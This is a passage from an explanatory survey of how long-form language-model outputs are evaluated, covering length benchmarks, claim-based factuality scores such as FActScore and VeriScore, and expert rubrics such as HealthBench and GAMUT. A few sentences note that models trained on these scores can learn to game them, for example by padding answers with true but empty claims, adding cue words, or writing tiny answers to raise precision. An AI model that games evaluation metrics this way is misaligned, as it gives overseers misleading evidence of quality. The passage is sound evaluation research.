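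If mistakes come in clusters, exact-match scores are hard to predict from average accuracy. A model that gets every step right in 99 of 100 equally long outputs and every step wrong in the other has 99% accuracy and a 99% exact-match score. A model that makes two mistakes in every 200-step output has the same accuracy but an exact-match score of zero. It would help if benchmarks reported both numbers.

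Whether exact match is the better measure depends on the use. A traveller who follows a route with one invented connection ends up stranded, so exact match seems fair for routes. A market report with two wrong figures out of 200 is still usable, but exact match would give it the same zero as a report with 150 wrong figures.

The LongProc results also come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of their task in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer without reasoning first. Length still matters, however. In the test by Panda and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model with about a trillion parameters, lost more than 55 points between 5 and 95 steps.

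### Two benchmarks called LongGenBench

Two teams independently chose the name LongGenBench, and their benchmarks have little else in common.

*LongGenBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) creates a long task by joining 30 or more questions from an existing test into one prompt. The model has to answer them all in order in a single response. The questions come from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and CommonSenseQA. A program extracts the answers and compares them with the known ones, so no judge is needed.

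Every model scored between 1.2 and 47.1 points lower than when it answered the questions one at a time. Three models that had all scored 79.6% on single GSM8K problems lost 8.4, 10.8 and 47.1 points, a difference that the original test could not have revealed. To check whether the long prompt caused the drop, Liu and colleagues gave two models the full list of questions but asked for only one answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 74.3% right this way and 55.3% when it had to answer every question.

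Some models may also have lost points because they had too little room for their working. The main experiments capped the output at 4,096 tokens, which leaves less than 120 tokens for each of 35 mathematics problems, and the control experiment doesn't rule out this explanation. The order of the questions also affected scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55.3% when the shortest questions came first and 47.3% when they kept the dataset's order. Ye and colleagues object more generally that the questions are unrelated, so the response is long without being a connected text.

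*LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks that are closer to writing, such as keeping a diary for a year, planning a restaurant's menus, designing a skyscraper floor by floor or laying out a city block by block. The outputs should run to about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The prompt also requires certain items at a single point (a small art gallery on floor 11), across a range (a corporate headquarters on floors 32 to 39) or at regular intervals (a garden on every tenth floor, starting from floor 20). A script places these items at random and keeps a list of them for scoring.

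This benchmark uses a language model as a judge, but only for a narrow question. A program splits the output into floors or diary entries and finds the ones on the list. The judge then reads each one and answers yes or no to a question like "Does this context include 'small art gallery'?" The question is so simple that the judge does little more than allow for differences in wording. It agreed with Wu, Hee and colleagues on all 300 examples that they labelled by hand.

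For example, a prompt might ask for a three-floor building with a coffee shop and a reception desk on the first floor and a washroom on every floor. If the model describes only two floors, with a coffee shop and washroom on the first and a washroom on the second, it has completed 2 of 3 floors and included 3 of 5 required items. The final score is the product of these fractions, 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%. The missing third floor lowers both fractions.

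No model did well. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini scored highest, with 32.4%. The larger GPT-4o scored 15.3%, partly because it sometimes wrote a few sample entries instead of the whole document. At 32,000 tokens, no model scored above 17%. GPT-4o's result suggests that the score depends heavily on whether a model attempts all 100 floors. That matters to a user who wants 100 floors, but it is separate from whether the model can recall what belongs on the eleventh.

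### Length volatility

A single output can also be misleading if the same request produces very different outputs each time. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, researchers ran each request five times and measured how much the length varied, mainly by dividing the standard deviation of the lengths by their mean. On a task with 100 sections and a target of 20,000 words, a model trained for long writing averaged 6,320 words with a standard deviation of 2,866, or 45% of the mean.

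Low variation isn't necessarily good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a variation of only 1.9% because it reliably stopped after about 176 words. This benchmark uses a program to check structured outputs such as code, but a judge scores the stories as in LongBench-Write, ignoring length. The judge gave Claude's stories 88.7%.

The team also required some individual sections to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword or follow a given theme. The paper describes all of these requirements as verifiable by a program, although deciding whether a section follows a theme seems closer to a judgement. In the longest version, a model had to write 500 sentences and meet a requirement in 100 of them. No model did so in more than 40. Two of the better models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

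Often the models had not written the missing sections at all. Some stopped early and added a polite closing remark. One wrote ten chapters of a story and then skipped to chapter 40, the last one required. The study appeared in 2026, but most of the models it tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

### What these tasks leave out

One objection to these tasks is that they don't measure good writing. Describing a route between cities requires no argument and no choices about what to include or how to phrase it. Even the diaries and building plans get credit only for including the required items. Wu, Hee and colleagues found that about 45% of the long outputs repeated themselves significantly, and that diary entries described warm weather even in December. Neither fault affected the score. They acknowledge that the benchmark may not capture creativity or specialized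 knowledge.

They reply that other writing depends on the basic ability to follow explicit instructions. If a model can't put an art gallery on the right floor when told to, it will probably struggle with the unstated demands of a story or an academic paper. Ye and colleagues make a similar case for LongProc. Its prompts explain how to solve each task, so the remaining difficulty is using scattered information and staying consistent over a long output. Ye and colleagues consider these abilities central to long-form generation. Isolating them also makes the results easier to interpret than a judge's overall mark.

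This is a good argument for taking failures seriously. A model that jumps from chapter 10 to chapter 40 has not written a usable novel, however good its prose. Xiao and colleagues found a similar decline with length in LongWeave, where the task involves more writing. But failures can also mislead. A novelist has to remember which characters know what, but never has to write out a complete record of their beliefs after every event, and a model might manage the first without the second. In ordinary use, a model could also write a short program to trace a route or do the arithmetic, which these tests don't allow.

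Success is even weaker evidence, because a model could pass every test here and still write dull reports that bury their main finding. Wu, Hee and colleagues state that performance under explicit constraints typically predicts performance under implicit ones, but they cite no evidence. One of their results suggests that the link may be weak. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for long writing scored 6.5% at 16,000 tokens, while the standard version scored 20.6%. The benchmark can't show whether the specialized model is worse at long documents in general or only at producing documents in numbered sections.

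## Splitting a text into claims and checking each one

Claim-based evaluation scores a response by extracting short statements from it, called claims, and looking up each one. The evaluator leaves the user's request unchanged. No program can determine whether a market report is good, but someone with the right sources can check its claim that a competitor cut its prices in March.

The main argument for splitting a text into claims is that long texts are usually only partly right. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A grader can't properly call such a sentence true or false, but can judge each claim in it separately, such as a date, a place or a job title.

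People also seem to agree more about claims than about whole texts. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), three annotators judged whether search results supported each of 50 claims, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.73. The specialists who chose between whole answers for Xu and colleagues reached 0.40 to 0.65. The *VERISCORE* annotators had an easier job because the evidence was in front of them, but the method is meant to make the job easier. Readers can also dispute each label separately.

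Some claims can be checked without a judge. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a system that uses a logic solver to compare financial claims with filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

### The procedure

Most versions have five steps.

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model goes through the text and writes out short statements that make sense on their own. "She moved there in 1891" becomes "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891".
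2. **Drop what nobody can check**, such as advice, opinions and fiction.
3. **Retrieve evidence.** A program searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about each claim.
4. **Label each claim.** A judge reads the claim and the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Many versions merge the last two labels into "unsupported".
5. **Aggregate the labels** into a score for the response, and average over responses.

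### FActScore

FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, is the simplest version. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in response $y$, and $C$ is the source, the score of the response is the share of its claims that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics, and died in Paris in 1934."

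| Claim | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Yes |
| Curie was born in 1867 | Yes |
| Curie won two Nobel Prizes | Yes |
| Both prizes were in physics | No, the second was in chemistry |
| Curie died in 1934 | Yes |
| Curie died in Paris | No, she died at a sanatorium in the Alps |

The biography scores 4/6, or 67%. Suppose the model also writes a second biography, with nine of ten claims supported, and declines to write a third. Its FActScore is the average of 67% and 90%, about 78%, with no penalty for declining.

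The formula gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong place of death lowers the score as much as a wrong prize. It also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself and that nobody could reasonably dispute whether it supports a claim. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because both assumptions roughly hold there.

Paid annotators checked biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. These figures are now only of historical interest, and the biographies averaged at most 155 words. A more important finding for longer texts is that claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning.

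Min and colleagues also automated the checking to save money. The automatic score came within two points of the human one when they used the best setup for each system. This is weak evidence that the individual claims were labelled correctly, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the score. Labelling claims at random would have come within nine points for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The setup that worked best for those two systems was about ten points off for Perplexity.

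### What SAFE and VeriScore changed

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which another team introduced in 2024, extends the method beyond biographies. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrites claims that contain vague references such as "he", and checks whether each claim is relevant enough to verify. It also adds a recall term, so a very short answer no longer gets a high score just for containing no mistakes.

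Song and colleagues found that SAFE still extracted statements that nobody could check ("I am 1000% better") or would want to check ("3.2 is a number"). It also split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", which meant counting the same information several times.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning claims that describe a single event or state together with the details that identify it. The extraction model's input includes up to three sentences before the current one and one after, which usually show what words like "he" or "there" refer to. In the VeriScore paper's comparison, raters preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the statements the raters disliked.

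VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of passages from nonfiction books and 0.03 in its stories. The method therefore works with real requests only if they ask for facts, because a short story contains nothing useful for it to measure.

This method can also be expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 responses from GPT-4o before they trained smaller models to do it. Researchers still rely on the method, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 checking the claims.

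### How many facts belong in a full answer

A model can raise its precision, the share of its claims that are supported, by writing very little. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with each of five methods meant to improve its accuracy. One of the retrained models answered requests for biographies in about three words. It had the highest precision of all, 37%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response.

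SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine precision with recall, using the F1 formula. If a response has $S$ supported claims, its recall is

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\ 1\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. But how should an evaluator choose $K$? Nobody knows how many facts a good answer to "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" contains. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that type of request.

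This makes a model's score depend on which other models are evaluated. Suppose a response has 16 claims, 12 of them supported, so precision is 0.75. If $K$ is 12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. If the other models write twice as much and $K$ rises to 24, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.60, though the response hasn't changed. In Amatya and colleagues' data, raising $K$ from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score on the same biographies from 0.44 to 0.33.

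A fixed $K$ also treats every request of one type alike. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriFact* that this overestimates coverage for simple questions and underestimates it for complex ones. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has a separate list of reference facts for each question, taken from popular Reddit answers or from the answers of four strong models. To make the lists reasonably complete, they had to remove open-ended requests such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" They therefore narrowed the requests to measure recall properly, although claim-based evaluation was supposed to make such narrowing unnecessary.

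Another option, used in *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), is to extract the reference facts from documents retrieved for each request. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for how central it is to the topic, so leaving out Curie's Nobel Prizes lowers the score more than leaving out her street address. But these ratings are the judge's opinion of what matters, so they reintroduce some of the judgement that the method had split into smaller checks. The benchmark GAMUT instead uses written rubrics to assess completeness.

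Even with a good list of reference facts, matching claims to it is difficult because, as *LongRecall* (2025) explains, several claims together can cover one fact. For example, a biography that gives Curie's dates of birth and death implies that she died at 66, even if no single claim states her age.

### What splitting loses

Extraction can change what a text means. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran SAFE's extractor on answers to 14 real user prompts, and four annotators reviewed the 451 extracted claims. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. One answer described how far the price of gold might fall if demand for jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall but left out the condition, so a checker would have assessed a prediction that wasn't in the answer. The extractor also missed an average of 1.24 relations of time or cause per answer.

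*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Two of its authors checked 410 claims from biographies and from texts on science and geography. One claim misstated the original, and 13 needed more context. The difference may come from the type of text, since a biography is mostly a list of facts, while an answer about the price of gold depends on conditions and causes. Research reports are probably more like the answer about gold, so the earlier figure of 13% seems the better guide for them.

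Newer extractors are designed to fix this. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) splits sentences and resolves references, then restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, adds background, and checks that each claim is verifiable. A language model carries out all of these steps and can make a mistake at any of them. Extraction can also vary between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the responses.

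In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a method that checks simple sentences whole and looks at the parts only when a sentence is complicated. They compared it with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences, using labels derived from human fact-checks. The two were practically tied at telling supported sentences from the rest, at 73.8% and 74.4% (guessing would get 50%). The new method got 57.1% at separating supported, false and undecided sentences, and VeriScore got 51.8% (guessing would get 33%). Splitting everything therefore brought no clear benefit here, and neither method was accurate enough to be trusted on a single sentence.

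### True claims that add up to a false text

Claim-based scoring treats a text as accurate if all its claims are. Chiang and Lee (2024) show in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that this can fail badly. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a man known for American football. The model combined them into one person, with the swimmer's birth year (1936) and the other man's death year (1970). Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, even though it describes someone who never existed.

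Chiang and Lee's correction, D-FActScore, groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page only. A biography that combines two men named Dick Hanley can therefore get credit for the facts about only one of them.

They collected 500 names that belong to several people on Wikipedia and gave each model retrieved passages that could cover more than one of them. Annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

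| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

The correction reverses the order of the last two models. Llama earned a high FActScore because it was better at copying sentences from the passages, but Tulu was better at telling people apart. Chiang and Lee chose names that would cause confusion, so the gaps would be much smaller for ordinary names. Still, a model writing a research report from dozens of web pages has many chances to merge two companies, two studies or two years of figures.

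D-FActScore handles mistaken identity but not false connections between facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, but the second does not explain the first.

An extractor could keep the connection by leaving the sentence whole, but the resulting claim may be hard to check. Song and colleagues discuss a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that one solidified the other, and search results rarely address such a link directly. Long claims like this tend to be judged unsupported whether or not they are true. Splitting them into shorter claims makes them easier to check but loses the argument that connects the parts.

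### Relevance, order and argument

Shuffling the paragraphs of a report would leave most of its claims intact, so its score would barely change. The score also doesn't reflect whether the conclusion follows from the evidence or whether the story has a gap. Min and colleagues give a mild example, an almost entirely accurate biography of Mary I of England. It states that she lost her place in the line of succession but doesn't explain how she regained it, although she became queen.

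VeriScore also does not measure whether a claim is relevant. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one of the models in the study by Amatya and colleagues responded that it had no information, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. VeriScore counted these statements as supported claims. It also credited near-duplicates separately, such as two versions of the statement that a woman was a community leader.

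Among the models that wrote full-length answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of more varied factual requests. Models trained on scores that count irrelevant claims can learn to raise those scores with true but empty phrases.

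Those drops are probably too large, because the filter was a language model that removed too much. Two authors labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

In the original human-scored FActScore, annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant, and it then counted against the biography. The automatic version, which replaces the annotators with a model, checks only whether a claim is true or false, so it doesn't penalize irrelevance.

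### Which source to check against

Unsupported claims are usually not false. Of 320 claims that annotators labelled for Song and colleagues, the search results supported 55% and contradicted only 3%. The rest were undecided, often because part of the claim didn't appear in any result. One undecided claim, that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, may well be true, but ten search snippets are unlikely to confirm or refute it.

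A low score can therefore mean that the text is wrong or that the source is thin. To tell these apart, Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims twice with the same judge, once against web search results and once against the subject's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote at length, precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia. The untrained model scored 35% with web results and 14% with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while the web results supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did.

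The evidence source also changed the models' ranking. Models trained with two of the methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the untrained model on web evidence and above it on Wikipedia. Changing the source changed scores more than any of the training methods did.

The hand-labelled claims suggest that VeriScore was too strict even when it used web search results. The two authors judged whether the search results supported each claim, and they agreed 78% of the time (a kappa of 0.50). On the claims where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, which means the search results did support about a third of the claims it rejected.

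Errors of that size can change a score a great deal. If the same rates held for all of the untrained model's biography claims, the share with real support would be roughly

$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57$$

rather than 35%. The true figure could be quite different, because the hand-labelled sample deliberately included more irrelevant claims than usual and the rates leave out claims on which the two authors disagreed. It does suggest that VeriScore's precision is safer for comparing models than for estimating how much of a text is accurate, and even the comparison assumes that its mistakes affect all models about equally.

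Search results also change over time, so someone who repeats the check next year may get different labels. FactRBench stores the complete web pages it retrieved so that other teams can check claims against the same evidence. However, a true claim still gets no credit if none of the stored pages mentions it.

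## Grading against criteria that experts wrote in advance

Checking a report's claims can show that they are true, but finding what the report leaves out requires a list of what it should contain. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, often with points attached, that somebody writes before the grading starts. For example, a pediatrician might decide that a good reply to the parent of a feverish baby asks the baby's age and doesn't recommend aspirin. A judge then decides whether each reply meets these criteria.

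The case for this approach is strong. The request can stay as the user wrote it, and the judge only has to answer narrow questions. An expert decides what a good answer contains and how much each part matters before seeing any output, which makes it hard to tailor the standard to a particular model. DeepResearch Bench offers less protection against such tailoring because its judge writes the criteria for each task. Anyone can inspect the expert's criteria, and a reader who disagrees with one can delete it and recompute every score from the same verdicts, which is impossible with an overall mark.

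Specific criteria seem to help judges. OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark has physician-written criteria for each of its health conversations. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested how well several judges could tell physicians' answers from deliberately bad ones. The judges did best with the criteria for the particular conversation. With general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, they often decided that both answers qualified, which produced ties. The test was probably easy, since a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from unrelated conversations.

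### From criteria to a score

Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is positive for something a good answer does and negative for a fault. If $m_i$ is 1 when the response meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

An expert might write these criteria for the open request about the sales table:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the report meet it? |
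|---|---|---|
| States that only 6 of the 20 salespeople met their targets | +5 | Yes |
| Discusses the risk of relying on one product | +3 | No |
| Gives a revenue figure that contradicts the table | −4 | Yes |

The report scores (5 − 4)/(5 + 3) = 0.125. Without the wrong figure it would have scored 0.625. Since the denominator includes only the positive weights, scores range from −0.5 for a report with only the wrong figure to 1 for a report with both findings and no wrong figure. Someone who finds the penalty too harsh can change the −4 to −2, which raises this report's score to 0.375.

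### Criteria for a single request

For *PROXYQA* (Tan and Guo, 2024), five researchers wrote 100 questions that each call for a report, such as how methods of splitting a large model across many processors developed. They listed the points that a satisfactory report must contain and wrote simple yes-or-no questions about them, 15.5 per report on average. The model that writes the report never sees the yes-or-no questions. A second model then answers them using only the report, and its accuracy is the report's score.

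Longer reports didn't necessarily score higher. The basic version of Llama 2 13B wrote the longest reports, at about 1,900 words, and scored 4%. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, averaged about 1,170 words and had the highest score, 39%.

Tan and Guo also had people compare reports by Bing and GPT-4 Turbo. ProxyQA's results matched individual votes 66% of the time, compared with at most 45% for a GPT judge that scored the reports directly. The test covered only 20 reports, and people agreed with one another only 52% of the time, so there was little consensus to match.

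ProxyQA cannot penalize invented material, as Tan and Guo acknowledge. A report that contains every key point gets full marks even if it also contains ten fabrications about other matters.

HealthBench can subtract points for faults like these. Its criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop the benchmark, which contains 5,000 conversations, including a harder set of 1,000. Published scores from OpenAI show how quickly models improved:

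| Model | All conversations | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 |

GPT-4o's answers on the hard set may have had some merit despite its score of zero, because penalties can cancel the points an answer earns. Average scores can also hide occasional bad answers. Worst-case performance matters to a patient who asks only once, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that it was about a third lower than average performance.

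Experts can disagree even on narrow questions. In HealthBench's own test of its grading, two or more physicians judged whether the same response met the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 such cases. The disagreement was mostly specific to the case, and very little of it came from some physicians being stricter than others or from some criteria being more contentious. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded.

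*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to research reports. It has 101 prompts, some of them from user forums and question-and-answer sites, and 2,593 criteria written by people, with 20 to 43 for each prompt. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second worked through them with the first, and a third made final changes. The paper calls these people experts, meaning people with a strong science or engineering background who are good at designing tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists.

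Some criteria cover what the prompt requests, and others cover what an informed reader would expect anyway, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. Weights run from −5 to +5. The judge can give half credit, so $m_i$ can be 0.5. Gemini's research tool scored highest, with 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's with 66.4% and Perplexity's with 56.6%. Without half credit, the scores were six to eight points lower, but the order stayed the same. Nearly half of the failures were in meeting unstated requirements or combining information from several sources.

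Longer reports from the Gemini and OpenAI tools tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues note that longer reports may meet more criteria, or that judges may favour longer reports even on narrow questions, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### One rubric for each type of document

Professionals often write the same kind of document repeatedly, so one rubric can serve many requests. *ExpertLongBench* has 11 such tasks, including clinical notes, protein descriptions and legal case summaries. The rubric for a legal case summary has 26 items, such as the cause of action and the remedy sought. The benchmark contains 1,050 samples, each with a human-written reference.

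The rubric states which topics the document must cover, and the reference supplies the correct content for each case. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, compare the two documents with a procedure called CLEAR:

1. A language model goes through the reference and extracts everything relevant to each rubric item, or writes "N/A" if there is nothing.
2. A language model does the same for the output under test.
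3. For each item, a judge decides whether the output contains everything in the reference, and whether the reference contains everything in the output.
4. Recall is the share of items that pass the first of these tests, precision is the share that pass the second, and F1 combines them.

Suppose the reference lists damages and an injunction as the remedy sought, and the output adds attorneys' fees. The output contains everything in the reference, so the item counts towards recall. But the reference doesn't mention fees, so the item doesn't count towards precision.

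In the 2025 tests, the best of 11 models had an average F1 of only 26.8. The later conference version of *ExpertLongBench* tested 15 models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 33.4. Ruan and colleagues found that the models wrote something for over 67% of the required items, but much of it was wrong. A reader who skims a legal summary for the expected headings could easily be misled.

These scores may understate how well the models did, because an answer can fail a whole item over one missing or extra detail. The benchmark also has fewer long texts than its name suggests. The references average more than 1,000 tokens in only two of the 11 tasks, both legal. The longest references are statements of the facts of a case. They average 5,155 tokens, and no model in the 2025 tests scored above 8 on that task.

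### Criteria generated from Wikipedia

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expert with an automated procedure, which lets it check far more details. The procedure started with 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links up to three steps away. A language model selected which links to keep, grouped them into coherent topics, and wrote a research request for each topic. It then turned every kept link into a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. This produced 144 requests and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per request. The systems under test receive only the request.

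The criteria form a tree, with the main article at the root and a branch for each line of research. Two reports can meet the same number of criteria even though one mentions every branch briefly and the other follows two branches in detail. *DRBench Pro* therefore calculates two scores. Breadth gives every branch equal weight. Depth rewards a report for covering consecutive links in a chain and gives less credit for material that comes after a gap. The overall score for a request is the geometric mean of the two:

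$$S = \sqrt{\text{breadth} \times \text{depth}}$$

Of the 16 systems tested, Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 57.0%. Grok 4.5 came second with 51.0%.

To see whether the tree improved the scores, Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. They combined the same verdicts on the criteria in different ways and compared the resulting scores with the experts' average ratings. The figures below are Spearman correlations, another form of rank correlation.

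| How the verdicts become a score | Correlation with experts' overall rating |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth combined | 0.83 |
| Coverage balanced across levels of the tree | 0.72 |
| Share of all criteria met | 0.60 |

How an evaluator adds up the criteria can therefore matter a great deal, even if the verdict on each criterion stays the same. The size of the gap is less certain because each correlation is an average over 12 requests, with only six reports per request. The experts also rated the same reports for breadth and depth, which may have led them to give those qualities more weight in their overall ratings.

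It isn't clear that users would want a report to meet all 306 criteria, because Wikipedia's links show which subjects are connected but not which connections answer the question. A short report that ignores most of the criteria could serve its reader better.

### Expressive rubrics and reliable checks

When experts explain what makes a good answer, they often mention things that don't fit into a list of separate requirements. For example, an answer about how an object reached its modern form has to put the stages in the right order. An answer about which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient should name several, but no particular dish is essential. A rubric that requires five specific dishes would be unfair to many good answers, but asking a judge whether an answer names "enough suitable dishes" brings back the broad judgement that rubrics are supposed to avoid.

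In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) propose writing the rubric in one form and grading with another. In their benchmark, GAMUT, a structured rubric describes the answer with five types of item, and fixed rules turn each item into simple checks.

| Type of item | Example | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | What the dish is called | One check |
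| Strict list | Its core ingredients | One check per ingredient |
| Flexible list | Other dishes that use an ingredient | "Mention at least 2 of the following", plus smaller credits for naming more |
| Process | How an object reached its modern form | One check per stage and at least one for the order |
| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One check for the other option and one for each point of comparison |

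Each check belongs to one of three levels: critical, valuable or background. The judge decides whether the answer meets the check, partly meets it, omits the content or contradicts it. If $M$, $P$, $O$ and $C$ are the numbers of these verdicts, the score for a level is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + O + 2C}$$

Suppose there are six critical checks, and an answer meets four, omits one and contradicts one. Its score is (4 − 2)/(4 + 1 + 2), or 0.29. Without the false statement, it would have scored 4/6, or 0.67, so omitting a point lowers the score less than getting it wrong. The final score weights the critical level at 0.6, the valuable level at 0.3 and the background level at 0.1.

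GAMUT has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, and 98% of their rubrics contain more than single facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%. Its score rose to 73.7% when the question included the object's name, so the model didn't have to recognize it. Omissions were much more common than errors. In the main test, Gemini's answers left out the content required by 29% of the rubric checks and contradicted 4%.

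Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, used as judges, ranked all 14 models identically, and their scores for each model differed by at most two points. A third judge gave scores 4 to 11 points higher but produced nearly the same ranking. This agreement is good evidence that the grading is reliable, but not that the scores match what knowledgeable readers think of the answers, because the comparison didn't involve people.

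*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) replaces the judge with a Python program. A language model reads the criteria once and writes the program, which can then score any number of answers. The program can include conditions that a simple sum can't express. For instance, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, it can penalize an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. Anyone can read the program, and it always gives the same answer the same score.

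They tested whether different methods gave the better of two responses a higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. Three language models each wrote programs in three versions, two of which could use existing text-analysis tools. This table gives the best result from the nine:

| Dataset | Pairs | Direct GPT-5.5 judge | Plain rubric with a judge | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
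| HealthBench | 255 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 94 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| HelpSteer (general requests) | 300 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The HealthBench result is close to chance. Random guessing on 255 pairs would do at least that well about one time in five, and the other eight programs scored between 0.40 and 0.52. The plain rubric did no better, but both methods used five general criteria rather than the physicians' criteria for each conversation. Dhole and Agichtein had already found the general criteria to be less effective.

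Programs did much better on the other two datasets, although their advantage over plain rubrics depends on the judge. On ArgQuality, a smaller judge that scored each criterion from 1 to 10, instead of answering yes or no, reached 0.90, practically matching the best program.

The main benefit of the programs is speed. The fastest ones took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, while the plain rubric took 1.7 seconds, a 192-fold difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote these fastest programs without extra tools, and they scored 0.48, 0.82 and 0.75 on the three datasets. They were not the most accurate on every dataset.

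Reading a program also shows how crude its standard can be. GPT-5.5's program for judging arguments contains lists of words that suggest reasons ("because", "given that") and evidence ("study", "percent"). Good arguments probably use such words more often, but bad arguments could use them too, and a model trained on the score could learn to add them.

### Answers that the experts did not foresee

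A rubric can only give credit for what its writers thought of. In one of GAMUT's examples, the flexible list contains seven dishes, and a response gets no credit for naming a valid eighth. In *ProxyQA*, several experts took turns adding questions to each other's lists, and every model's score fell as the lists grew. The first expert had left out points that the others considered important, and the models did worse on those points. The list may still have been incomplete after the fifth expert's additions.

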